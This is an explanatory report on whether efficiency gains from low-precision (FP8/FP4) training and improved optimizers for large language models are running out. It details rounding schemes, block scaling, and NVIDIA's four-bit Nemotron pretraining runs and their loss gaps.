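# Are optimizer and low-precision training gains running out?

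## What lower precision and better optimizers save, and what exhaustion would mean

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) from the tokens before it. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. In pretraining, the long first stage of building the model, specialized chips adjust these weights using a very large body of text. This report covers two of the many ways developers can make pretraining cheaper. One is to do the arithmetic with fewer bits per number, which makes it less precise but faster. The other is to improve the optimizer, the rule that determines how each weight changes, so that the model learns as much from less text.

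Lower precision and better optimizers have already produced large savings, but it is not obvious how much more either can save. The answer matters for forecasting as well as engineering. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that many forecasts of AI capabilities assume training efficiency will keep improving along a smooth exponential. That would require a steady supply of new savings.

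### One training step and its cost

Each training step uses one batch of text. In the forward pass, the network processes the text through layers of multiplications and gives, at every position, a probability for each possible next token. The pretraining loss is the cross-entropy, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one in ten gives a loss of 2.30 and one in five gives 1.61, so lower is better. The backward pass then works back through the layers to compute the gradient, which shows for each weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The optimizer uses the gradient to update every weight. The standard setup in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) runs 250,000 of these steps with batches of 512 passages of 1,024 tokens, or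 about 131 billion tokens in all.

Nearly all of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, so its amount is easy to estimate. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass needs two more matrix multiplications of the same size, as How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives: one gives the gradient for the weights themselves, the other passes the gradient down to the layer below. That adds 4 operations. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens the total is therefore

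C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The weight update adds little to this total, at least for simple optimizers, because it touches each weight once per step, while the two passes use each weight at least once for every token in the batch. The formula also leaves out the part of attention (the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones) whose compute grows with the length of the passage. For a typical design, How To Scale Your Model estimates that part at T/8W of the rest, where T is the passage length in tokens and W is the width of the network. When both are 8,192, it adds an eighth. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many "expert" blocks, N should count only the parameters that a token uses.

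### Cheaper operations and fewer operations

The formula gives a number of operations and not a time. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* connects the two by writing the same quantity as throughput multiplied by training time, so that

time ≈ 6 × N × D ÷ operations per second.

Lower precision increases the divisor, while a better optimizer reduces D, or equivalently the number of steps at a fixed batch size.

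How far the divisor can move depends on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* (November 2026) gives these figures for NVIDIA's GB300, where a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second:

| Format | Bits per value | Peak speed (petaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 2.5 |
| MXFP8 | 8.25 | 5 |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 15 |

The fractions of a bit come from scale factors that small blocks of values share. The ratios are not fixed. *SNIP* (2026), a paper on mixing precisions within one model, puts FP4 throughput on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips at only twice that of FP8 and four times that of BF16.

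Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of text takes 1.2 × 10²² operations. A hundred GB300s running in BF16 at 40% of their peak perform 10¹⁷ operations per second and finish in about 33 hours. If every operation ran in MXFP8 at 40% of their MXFP8 peak, the run would take under 17 hours but still need the same number of operations. If a new optimizer instead reached the same loss after 160 billion tokens, a token speedup of 1.25, the BF16 run would need 9.6 × 10²¹ operations and take about 27 hours. With both improvements, the run would take about 13 hours.

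Both savings have drawbacks. Fewer bits mean fewer representable numbers and so more rounding. If a format can hold 3 and 4 but nothing between them, to use Thinking Machines Lab's example, then 3.2 becomes 3, and errors of this kind recur in every layer at every step. If they leave the finished model with a higher loss, the developer has to make up the difference with more training, and even a small difference takes a lot of compute. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050. Doubling the compute therefore lowers the loss by only about 3.4%, and making up a loss that is 1% too high takes about 22% more compute. The exponent varies with the data and the method of fitting, so 22% is only a rough estimate. Still, a loss gap that looks negligible on a chart can cancel much of the saving from lower precision.

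Studies of algorithmic progress mostly count floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Hernandez (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, for example, measured how many fewer operations a network needs to reach a fixed result. This method captures all of the saving from a better optimizer, which reduces the number of operations, but none of the saving from lower precision, which makes each operation cheaper. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, a post on the LessWrong forum, gives this gap as a reason to look at training time as well. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, warns of the opposite mistake, counting the same gain twice. Suppose a developer buys chips that support a lower-precision format, its engineers make the format work, and costs fall by a factor of 1.3. An analyst would make this mistake by recording that saving as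 algorithmic progress and also recording the new chips' higher speed as hardware progress.

### From FP32 to FP4, and from SGD to Muon

Neural networks were long trained in FP32, which uses 32 bits per value. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) traces the move to 16 bits to a 2017 demonstration that FP16 could match FP32 accuracy for many models, and to 2019 work on BF16, which keeps the wide range of FP32 in half the space and has since become the default 16-bit format. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) proposed an 8-bit standard. Llama 3.1 still trained in BF16, according to Glenn Lockwood's notes on reduced-precision training, while DeepSeek-V3 used FP8. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model with most of its matrix multiplications in FP4. A year later, Thinking Machines Lab used 4-bit arithmetic in the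 forward passes of its Inkling 2 Small, from the start of pretraining to the end of reinforcement learning. A run described as FP8 or FP4 uses that format for most of its multiplications, but not for everything. NVIDIA's model kept 16% of its linear layers in BF16, and its attention components and embeddings in BF16 or FP32. *SNIP*, like DeepSeek-V3, keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32.

Optimizers have changed less often. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, moves every weight against its gradient at the same rate. Adam and its variant AdamW scale each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Kaplan and colleagues were already using Adam for most of their models in 2020. Muon, a newer method, treats each weight matrix as a whole. Adam is dominant, but how much compute it saves over SGD is less settled. Gundlach and colleagues found that the choice of optimizer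 made less than a factor of 2 difference in compute on a small model, and they cite a 2025 result in which well-chosen settings bring SGD very close to Adam.

### Three meanings of exhaustion

In late 2024 Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and Allen AI, saw a new paper on precision as clear evidence that the field had reached the limits of quantization, which means rounding values to a low-precision format. The Decoder's *Scaling laws for precision* reported his view, which also covered 8-bit training of large models. NVIDIA's 4-bit model followed within a year. Whether that model refutes him depends on what "limit" means, since people who say a source of efficiency is running out can mean at least three things.

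A **hard bound** is a value that a quantity cannot pass, whatever anyone invents. Byrnes points out that quantization cannot go below 1 bit and that a chip cannot run at more than 100% utilization. If speed rose in proportion as the number of bits fell, going from 4 bits to 1 would make the arithmetic four times as fast, and lower precision could then give no further speedup. A run at 40% utilization can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from better scheduling. The bound on bits is firmer than the bound on speed, though. On the GB300, going from MXFP8 to NVFP4 triples peak speed while the bits per value fall by less than half, because NVIDIA designed the chip to favor the smaller format. For an optimizer, the corresponding bound is the smallest number of tokens from which any update rule could reach a given loss, which is much harder to establish than the 1-bit limit.

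With **shrinking returns**, there is no wall, but each new method adds less than the one before. Suppose successive optimizers improve on their predecessors by 40%, 20%, 10% and so on, halving each time. The first four together give a factor of 1.94, and all later ones combined would raise the total only to about 2.04. Gains can also be small without shrinking. Twenty successive improvements of 5% multiply to 2.65, with no sign of an end. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports that in a public contest to train a small model quickly, most records beat the previous one by a modest factor. This would be evidence of exhaustion only if the factors were falling or each took longer to find.

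A method can perform as specified and still leave the length of a training run almost unchanged. NVFP4 has three times the peak speed of MXFP8, but Thinking Machines Lab used it only for the forward passes of the expert layers, and pretraining in its largest jobs became 8% faster. The forward pass accounts for 2 of the 6 operations per parameter and token, so even if all of it had run three times as fast, a run consisting entirely of matrix multiplication would have sped up by only about 29%. PyTorch's *MXFP8 Training for MoEs* describes a similar gap when moving from 16 to 8 bits, with multiplications up to twice as fast but a whole run only 1.3 times as fast. Slower steps can also reduce the gain from a better optimizer. If an optimizer cuts the tokens needed by a factor of 1.25 but each step takes 15% longer, the real speedup is less than 9%.

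A hard bound is permanent, but one good idea can end a period of shrinking returns. Gains that exist only on paper sometimes become real when new hardware supports them, as with FP8. Lockwood relays an NVIDIA estimate that DeepSeek's FP8 recipe trained only 38% faster than BF16, on chips with twice the peak speed in FP8 but no built-in support for fine-grained scale factors. Software had to apply the factors in the middle of each multiplication. The next generation of chips applies them in hardware, and Lockwood expects a speedup of 50 to 60% there.

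### Headroom on a logarithmic scale

Headroom is the further gain a source of efficiency could provide before reaching a limit. Like the gains already made, it is a factor, and factors multiply, as Hernandez points out for hardware and algorithms. Comparing factors fairly therefore requires a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings.

According to a slide in Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), single chips became a thousand times faster over ten years through changes in number formats (about 16×), more complex instructions (12.5×), better manufacturing (2.5×) and sparsity, the skipping of zeros (2×). These speeds are for inference, the running of finished models, so they are weak evidence about training, but gains multiply in training too. Because the factors multiply, their contributions can be compared in doublings, and number formats account for 4 out of about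 10. A later version of the slide, hosted by the National Academies, includes FP4 and raises the factor for formats to 32×, which adds one doubling to the earlier four.

Headroom works the same way. Suppose lower precision could still make training 4 times as fast, and better optimizers could make it 1.5 times as fast. Together they would make it 6 times as fast, which is about 2.6 doublings, 2 of them from lower precision. If a forecast needs efficiency to double every year and nothing else contributes, these gains would last a little over two and a half years. Another source that could make training only 1.1 times as fast would add less than two months.

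Multiplying separate gains together assumes that they are independent, but they often overlap. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from several changes to a small model, first one at a time and then all together, relative to an older type of network called an LSTM. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the combined changes gave only 7.9, about a third fewer doublings than expected.

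## How four-bit training controls rounding error

Rounding errors are large at four bits, which allow only sixteen codes. The version of FP4 that current chips support has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction, or E2M1 for short. It can represent

0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6.

Two of the sixteen four-bit codes represent zero, which leaves fifteen distinct values. The positive ones are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so the gaps widen as the values grow. The largest is only 12 times the smallest. In E4M3, an FP8 format with four exponent bits and three fraction bits, that ratio is about 229,000.

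### How one large value erases its neighbors

Weights and gradients can be far larger or smaller than the values FP4 can represent, so training software divides them by a scale factor before rounding and multiplies by the same factor afterward. *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares FP4 to a ruler with fifteen marks, which the scale factor positions over the data.

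The usual scale maps the largest magnitude to 6. For eight values whose largest magnitude is 1.2, the scale is 1.2 ÷ 6 = 0.2. Dividing −0.9 by 0.2 gives −4.5, which rounds to −4, and multiplying by the scale again gives −0.8. If the largest magnitude were an outlier of 12 instead, the scale would be 2, and −0.9 would become −1.

| Original value | Rounded, scale 0.2 | Rounded next to an outlier, scale 2 |
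|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (outlier: 12) | 1.2 | 12 |
| −0.9 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 0.62 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0.43 | 0.4 | 0 |
| −0.31 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.22 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.13 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −0.08 | −0.1 | 0 |

The outlier itself survives exactly, but five of the other seven values become zero.

### Block scaling in MXFP4 and NVFP4

If a whole weight matrix shares one scale, a single outlier could increase the rounding error of millions of values. Block scaling gives each short run of values its own scale, so an outlier affects only its own block. MXFP4, an open industry standard, uses blocks of 32 values and an 8-bit scale that must be a power of two. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 values and an 8-bit scale in the E4M3 format, which can also represent values between powers of two.

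*MXCode* (2026) gives the storage cost per value as the bits of the value itself plus the bits of the scale divided by the block size:

- MXFP4: 4 + 8 ÷ 32 = 4.25 bits
- NVFP4: 4 + 8 ÷ 16 = 4.5 bits

NVFP4 also has one 32-bit scale for the whole tensor, meaning the full array of numbers, such as a layer's weight matrix. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this adds about two millionths of a bit per value. NVFP4 needs this scale because its E4M3 block scales only run from 1/512 to 448, while MXFP4's run from 2⁻¹²⁷ to 2¹²⁷. The tensor-wide scale first brings the largest value in the tensor to 6 × 448, so that the block scales fit within their range.

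NVFP4 uses the extra quarter of a bit for smaller blocks and a finer scale. In the example above, the ideal scale was 0.2. MXFP4 would have to use 0.25, the next power of two. The 1.2 would then become 4.8, round to 4 and come back as 1, and the −0.9 would come back as −1. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* works out the worst case, in which the largest value in a block is just above 3 after scaling. The codes for 4 and 6 then go unused, and half of the format's already small range is lost.

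This seems to be the main weakness of MXFP4. *M2XFP* (2026) found that keeping just the largest value of each block in 16 bits brought it almost level with NVFP4. Smaller blocks also help. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) found that going from 32 values per block to 16 cut the share of activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) that round to zero from 20% to 13%. In *FP4 All the Way* (2025), Chmiel, Fishman and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter model with several block sizes and scale formats, and saw diminishing returns below 16 values. E4M3 was one of the two best scale formats.

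### What each multiplication tolerates

A training step performs three matrix multiplications for each linear layer, and each has two inputs that can be rounded, so there are six places to round. The forward pass multiplies the activations by the weights. The backward pass multiplies the gradient from the next layer by the weights to get the input gradient, and by the saved activations to get the weight gradient.

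Rounding error needs to be small in the forward pass because the network makes its predictions with rounded weights and activations. Coarse rounding limits what the network can express, even if the errors average to zero. NVIDIA traced most of the remaining loss gap in its 12-billion-parameter model to the forward pass.

The backward pass tolerates larger errors if they are random. As Thinking Machines Lab explains, the weight update averages over many tokens in a batch, and random rounding errors largely cancel in that average, while errors biased in one direction do not cancel and can compound across layers and steps. The input-gradient multiplication works on each token separately, but its results feed into the weight gradients of all the layers below, so bias in those results also spreads.

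### Biased and unbiased rounding over many steps

Suppose that a gradient entry, after scaling, is 1.2 at every step. Rounding to the nearest FP4 value gives 1 each time, an error of 0.2 that never changes sign. Stochastic rounding picks one of the two neighboring values at random and makes the nearer one more likely:

probability of rounding up = (value − lower neighbor) ÷ (upper neighbor − lower neighbor).

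If the nearest available values are 1 and 1.5, stochastic rounding rounds 1.2 up with probability 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 and down with probability 0.6. The average result is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.2. The standard deviation of one rounding is 0.5 × √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.24. If each step draws its random number independently, the standard deviation of the total rounding error grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

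| Steps | True total | Error with nearest rounding | Typical error with stochastic rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 120 | 20 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 12,000 | 2,000 | 24 |

Stochastic rounding is slightly worse than nearest rounding on a single step, but after 10,000 steps it is off by about 0.2%, compared with 17% for nearest rounding. Nearest rounding would do even worse with an entry of 0.2, which it would round to 0 every time, so the weight would never change.

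The example overstates the damage because real gradients vary from step to step, so some of their nearest-rounding errors also cancel. The bias remains, and NVIDIA lists three sources of it: values that tend to lie on one side of the midpoint between two levels, small values that round to zero, and large values that hit the maximum. *Efficient Quantization Training with Stochastic Rounding via Structured Subspace Randomness* (2026) notes that the square-root error growth under stochastic rounding depends on independent draws, and that sharing random thresholds between values breaks this assumption.

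### Stochastic rounding and its noise

A chip can round stochastically by adding a random number to the value and then rounding to the nearest level. Stochastic rounding alone does not remove all bias. Tseng, Yu and Park (2025), in *Training LLMs with MXFP4*, found that the standard MXFP4 procedure can leave scaled values between 6 and 8, which it then cuts to 6. This affects about 3% of entries. They multiply all scaled values by 3/4 before rounding, so that none exceeds 6. This shrinks the product of two inputs to 9/16 of its true size, so they multiply the result by 16/9 to restore it.

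NVIDIA applies stochastic rounding only to gradients, in both backward multiplications. Training a 1.2-billion-parameter model diverged when it also tried the method on weights or activations. Chmiel and colleagues also round the saved activations stochastically when computing the weight gradient, while *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) tests a version that stochastically rounds only the gradient going into the input-gradient multiplication. All three use nearest rounding in the forward pass, because stochastic rounding is unbiased but adds more noise. Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues (2026), in *Quartet II*, measured the mean squared error of rounding normally distributed values to NVFP4. It was 0.0090 for nearest rounding and 0.0235 for stochastic rounding, 2.6 times as much.

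Much of that noise is avoidable. Panferov and colleagues' method, MS-EDEN, applies a random rotation to the values and then rounds them to the nearest level. For each block of 16, it calculates a correction factor that offsets the bias from this rounding. It multiplies the block's scale by this factor, which usually lies between 0.94 and 1.06. An 8-bit scale is too coarse to store such small corrections, so the method rounds the scale stochastically. Stochastic rounding therefore applies to one 8-bit number per block instead of sixteen 4-bit ones. The result is still unbiased, and its mean squared error of 0.0094 is barely above that of nearest rounding.

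In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) tested this in larger runs. They started from NVIDIA's recipe and changed one component after another in a model with about 32 billion parameters, of which each token uses 3.2 billion. The largest single improvement came from switching the gradients to MS-EDEN and the other backward inputs to Four Over Six. For each block, Four Over Six tries mapping the largest value to 4 and to 6, and keeps whichever gives less error. In the first example above, mapping 1.2 to 4 makes −0.9 exact and lowers the total squared error by about 15%. But choosing between two scales introduces a bias, so Agrusa and colleagues do not use Four Over Six on gradients.

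### Spreading outliers with Hadamard transforms

Small blocks limit how many values an outlier affects, but the other values in its block still lose precision. A Hadamard transform spreads the outlier across a group of values before rounding. It replaces the values with sums of the whole group, each using a different pattern of plus and minus signs and divided by the square root of the group's size. A group with one 12 and fifteen zeros becomes sixteen values of magnitude 3. The scale can then be four times smaller, which leaves finer steps for the group's other values.

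If both inputs to a multiplication go through the Hadamard transform along the dimension being summed, the transform cancels in the product and doesn't need to be undone: (AH)(HᵀB) = AB. The transform can also create an outlier, since it would turn sixteen equal values of 3 into a single 12 and fifteen zeros. The random version first flips the signs of randomly chosen inputs, so that such regular patterns rarely line up with the matrix.

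The transform also makes stochastic rounding less noisy. Tseng and colleagues proved that it changes the bound on the variance of a rounded dot product from growing linearly with the block size to growing logarithmically. The bound also comes to depend on the norms of the two vectors instead of their largest entries, so the gain is greatest when a few entries dominate.

Experiments also show that the transform does not help everywhere. In NVIDIA's 1.2-billion-parameter model, applying it to the weight-gradient multiplication improved the loss, but applying it to the other two multiplications made the loss worse. NVIDIA suspects that the transform also adds rounding error, which can outweigh the benefit where outliers are mild. The results also varied with model size. Random signs made no difference in the small model but helped the 12-billion-parameter one. Groups of 4 worked as well as groups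 of 16 in the small model but worse in the large one.

### Keeping the two passes consistent

Chips require the values in a block to lie along the dimension over which the multiplication sums. For a weight matrix, that dimension changes between the forward and backward passes, so a weight belongs to a row block in one pass and a column block in the other, and can round to two different values. A weight of 0.43 becomes 0.4 in a row whose largest value is 1.2, but 0 in a column that contains a 12. The backward pass then computes the gradient of a slightly different network from the one used in the forward pass. Randomly rounding the gradients cannot average out this mismatch.

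NVIDIA's remedy is two-dimensional scaling, in which each 16-by-16 square of weights shares one scale. Transposing the weights keeps the same values together in each square, so the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights. However, each scale now covers 256 values instead of 16, which raises the error of nearest rounding from 0.0090 to 0.0124 in Panferov and colleagues' measurements. Two-dimensional scaling also restricts where the Hadamard transform can be used, because transforming the weights for the backward pass would make them inconsistent with the forward pass again. The weight-gradient multiplication does not involve the weights, so NVIDIA uses the transform only there.

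Newer work favors fine scales in the forward pass. Panferov and colleagues keep blocks of 16 and, for the backward pass, round the already rounded weights again along the other dimension. This second rounding is unbiased, so on average the backward pass uses the same weights as the forward pass. Agrusa and colleagues found that replacing two-dimensional scaling with fine blocks and a second rounding lowered the loss. Larger Hadamard transforms, which could then be used in both backward multiplications, lowered it further. They also warn that weaker recipes often looked better at first, and that the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens. Many comparisons of four-bit methods train on fewer tokens than that.

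### Layers that stay in higher precision

The last remedy is to keep some layers in higher precision. NVIDIA found that the final layers produce the largest rounding errors in their weight gradients, and need more range and finer steps than FP4 offers. Keeping the last four blocks of its 1.2-billion-parameter model in higher precision stabilized training, while keeping only the first four did not. In the much larger model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA also kept the final 16 of 108 layers in higher precision, along with the attention projections, the embeddings and several other parts.

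It is not clear that every model needs protected layers. Agrusa and colleagues' best recipe still failed on an 8-billion-parameter model when they quantized all the layers, which suggests that better rounding alone cannot replace the protection. Hu, Luschi and Balanca (2026), in *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining*, argue that the format of the scale is part of the problem. A scale is never negative, so they use its sign bit as a fifth exponent bit, which raises the largest possible scale from 448 to 61,440. With this change they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 189 billion tokens without Hadamard transforms or protected final layers. That run was too short to rule out the failure Agrusa and colleagues saw, which appeared only after 300 billion tokens. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a much longer run. Its model trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4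 without exempting the first or last layers, before a final stage in BF16. That model is smaller and has an unusual design, so the need for protected layers may depend on the architecture.

### What changes at three and two bits

Three bits allow at most eight codes and two bits at most four. *INT v.s. FP* (2025) defines the largest code in a symmetric integer format at b bits as 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1, which gives seven levels at three bits, from −3 to 3, and three levels at two bits, −1, 0 and 1. Three bits are less of a step down from FP4 than the number of levels suggests, because the widest gap between levels is a third of the block's largest value in both. The loss is in the fine levels near zero. At two bits, five of the eight example values become zero even without an outlier, the same five that became zero in FP4 with one.

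Smaller blocks could make up for some of this, but scales take up a larger share of storage when the values have fewer bits. With an 8-bit scale for every 16 values, a three-bit format uses 3.5 bits per value and a two-bit format uses 2.5. Going from four bits to two therefore shrinks the data by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2. With blocks of 8, a two-bit format would use 3 bits per value, a third of that for scales.

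Stochastic rounding also becomes noisier below four bits. A gradient entry 1/24 the size of the largest in its block lies halfway between zero and the first FP4 level. Its rounding variance is 7 times as large in the three-bit integer format as in FP4, and 23 times as large in the two-bit one. Averaging the noise down to FP4's level would take 7 or 23 times as many independent roundings. The extra noise affects training less if most of the gradient's noise already comes from the random choice of text in each batch.

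Chmiel and colleagues estimate that low-precision gradients become ineffective once the typical gradient entry falls below √3 times the standard deviation of the rounding noise. Their derivation makes strong simplifying assumptions. If the loss curves equally in all directions, their formula implies that a step at this threshold still achieves three quarters of the improvement it would make without rounding noise, so progress slows there but does not stop. If all entries behaved like the one above, training would reach the threshold with gradients 2.6 times as large at three bits as in FP4, and 4.8 times as large at two bits. Chmiel and colleagues propose finishing the run with a more precise backward pass, which closed the loss gap in their test on a 60-million-parameter model. With fewer bits, the switch would have to come earlier, so less of the run would benefit from low-precision arithmetic.

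## Loss and stability in four-bit pretraining runs

*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes the first public four-bit run over trillions of tokens. NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and a matching model in FP8 for comparison. The relative loss gap, the percentage by which the NVFP4 model's loss exceeded the FP8 model's, stayed below 1% for the first 8 trillion tokens. NVIDIA then lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, and the gap grew to slightly more than 1.5%.

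FP8 also rounds values, so the gap to a BF16 model could be a little larger. NVIDIA simulated NVFP4 in this run by rounding values to that format and then multiplying them in BF16, according to its later white paper, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). The run is therefore evidence about loss but not speed.

The two models' benchmark scores were similar. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the NVFP4 model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The NVFP4 model did better on the GSM8K math test (92.3% against 89.1%) and worse on two coding tests, by about 2.5 and 3 points. NVIDIA suspects that the lower coding scores are due to noise, because one of them dropped at the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the model).

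NVIDIA also removed most of the gap by switching to higher precision near the end of training. Switching from NVFP4 to BF16 at 8.2 trillion tokens, around the start of the learning-rate decay, matched the FP8 model's loss. Switching only the forward pass cut the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, with about 6% of the run's total computation in BF16. Switching only the backward pass did not help. A switch in the last 1% of training closed much of the gap but not all, presumably because the updates were too small by then.

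### The Nemotron 3 models

NVIDIA next used NVFP4 to train two of its three Nemotron 3 mixture-of-experts models. It first tested the recipe, this time with real four-bit multiplications, on the smallest design, Nano, and on a larger model that uses 8 billion parameters per token. The loss gap to BF16 was under 1% on Nano and under 0.6% on the larger model. Over 1 trillion tokens, the larger model's benchmark scores stayed close to those of the same model trained in BF16. However, the Nano model NVIDIA released was a BF16 model.

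NVIDIA trained Super, which has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion per token, on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a test of whether switching to higher precision late in training would help. At 19 trillion tokens, 1 trillion before the learning-rate decay, NVIDIA switched a copy of the model to MXFP8 and trained it for another 1.6 trillion tokens. The loss improved, but no benchmark showed a sustained gain, so NVIDIA finished the main run in NVFP4.

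The number of weight gradients that were exactly zero also grew during Super's training, reaching 7% of the parameters by the end. To find the cause, NVIDIA trained Nano for 1 trillion tokens in each format, and NVFP4 produced about three times as many zeros as BF16. In BF16 many of these gradients were tiny but not zero, and switching a partly trained model back to BF16 brought the count down to normal. The zeros seemed to coincide with channels in the expert layers whose weights were shrinking toward zero. The BF16 Nano developed a similar pattern, but only after many more tokens, so NVIDIA believes that four-bit rounding makes the weights in weak channels shrink faster. It is unclear whether the finished model loses anything useful as a result.

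### Ultra and its BF16 branches

Ultra, the largest of the three, has 550 billion parameters, of which each token uses 55 billion. NVIDIA trained it on 20 trillion tokens in NVFP4. A second full run in BF16 would have been very expensive, so the company took checkpoints at three points, switched all tensors to BF16 and continued each for 74 billion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives the gap between the main run and each branch:

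| Start of branch | Gap over the first 5 billion tokens | Gap over the last 5 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 0.27% | 0.33% |
| 10 trillion tokens | 0.28% | 0.34% |
| 16 trillion tokens | 0.25% | 0.03% |

These gaps, all below 0.4%, are the smallest in any large four-bit run. But a BF16 branch is only a proxy for a full BF16 run, because it starts from weights produced by trillions of tokens of four-bit training. Switching to BF16 stops new rounding errors but does not undo any effects of earlier ones on the weights. The branches also had little time to recover, since they trained for only 74 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of the run. By contrast, the 12-billion-parameter model caught up with its baseline over 1.8 trillion tokens, which included most of the learning-rate decay.

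For both reasons, the true gap is probably larger than the first two branches suggest. Those branches also ran before the learning-rate decay, during which the smaller model's gap grew from under 1% to over 1.5%. If Ultra's gap grew by the same factor, it would have ended at 0.5% or more. By the last row, both the NVFP4 run and the BF16 branch were diverging and their losses rose together, so the 0.03% gap there does not indicate an improvement.

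### Ultra's two divergences

The first divergence came at about 8 trillion tokens. NVIDIA traced it to the output layer, which turns the network's final activations into a score for each possible next token. A chip processes a batch in parts and adds up the gradients from each part. To send less data between chips, NVIDIA had changed this running sum from FP32 to BF16 for the output layer.

Ultra also has two extra blocks that learn to predict tokens further ahead. They share the output layer with the main model, but each one's loss has only 0.05 times the weight of the main loss, so their gradients are small. BF16 has only seven fraction bits, so the next value above 1 is about 1.008. If the running sum is 1 and the next contribution is 0.003, the result rounds back to 1, however many times 0.003 is added. Rounding essentially erased the extra blocks' contributions. The second block's loss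 began to spike before the main loss did. NVIDIA went back to an earlier checkpoint and switched back to FP32 sums, and training became stable again.

This failure shows a limit of 16-bit accumulation, at least when some contributions are much smaller than others. It reveals little about four-bit multiplication, which NVIDIA kept using for about another 8 trillion tokens after the repair. The 12-billion-parameter model's gradient sums had stayed in FP32 throughout.

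The second divergence came at about 16 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA did not find the cause. It did find two warning signs:

- **Uneven use of experts.** In the first expert layer, the busiest expert initially handled 4.8 times its even share of tokens. By 12 trillion tokens this had risen to about 12 times, while the typical layer stayed near 1.2.
- **Growing activations.** Activations in the early layers began to grow at about 7.5 trillion tokens and spiked sharply at around 11 trillion. In Nano and Super they had grown at first and then settled.

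Switching all tensors to BF16 did not stop the divergence, but lowering the learning rate helped. NVIDIA returned to a checkpoint at about 15 trillion tokens and began decaying the learning rate immediately, testing schedules of 5 trillion and 10 trillion tokens. It then ended the run at 20 trillion tokens, earlier than planned.

Switching to BF16 did not stop the divergence, so new rounding errors from four-bit arithmetic were probably not the immediate cause. Earlier NVFP4 training may still have contributed, because the BF16 branch started from weights trained in four-bit for 16 trillion tokens, and activations had been growing abnormally for half of that time. To find out whether rounding caused the problem, NVIDIA would have needed a BF16 run that began before 7.5 trillion tokens and continued past 16 trillion. Its BF16 branch from 5 trillion tokens ended long before the first warning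 sign. Super trained stably on 25 trillion tokens with the same recipe, which is some evidence against a general limit on four-bit training, although Super is less than a quarter of Ultra's size.

### Comparing recipes and formats

No Nemotron 3 run at this scale has a full BF16 counterpart, and the best-controlled comparison is smaller. Agrusa and colleagues trained a dense 8-billion-parameter model and Nano on 1 trillion tokens each, using BF16, NVIDIA's 2025 recipe and their own improved recipe. With the improved recipe, final loss was just under 1.2% above BF16 on the dense model and just under 0.81% above it on Nano. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with the 2025 recipe. Three runs of the 2025 recipe differed in final training loss by at most 0.03% on the dense model and 0.06% on Nano, so the improvements are well outside the noise. With both recipes, the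 gap grew during the learning-rate decay, as it had in the 12-billion-parameter run. Most other comparisons are much shorter, so their rankings of recipes may not hold in longer runs.

Taghian, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs*, tested a four-bit format from Huawei. HiFloat4 gives each block of 64 values 32 bits of scale information at three levels, so it takes 4.5 bits per value, the same as NVFP4. No Ascend chip supports it yet, so Taghian and colleagues simulated all three formats in BF16. They trained three models on 50 billion tokens, with these gaps to BF16:

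| Model | Parameters used per token | MXFP4 | NVFP4 | HiFloat4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPangu-1B | 1 billion | 1.75% | 1.26% | 1.25% |
| Qwen3-MoE-30B | 4.6 billion | 1.55% | 0.99% | 0.88% |
| Llama3-8B | 8 billion | 1.44% | 0.99% | 0.85% |

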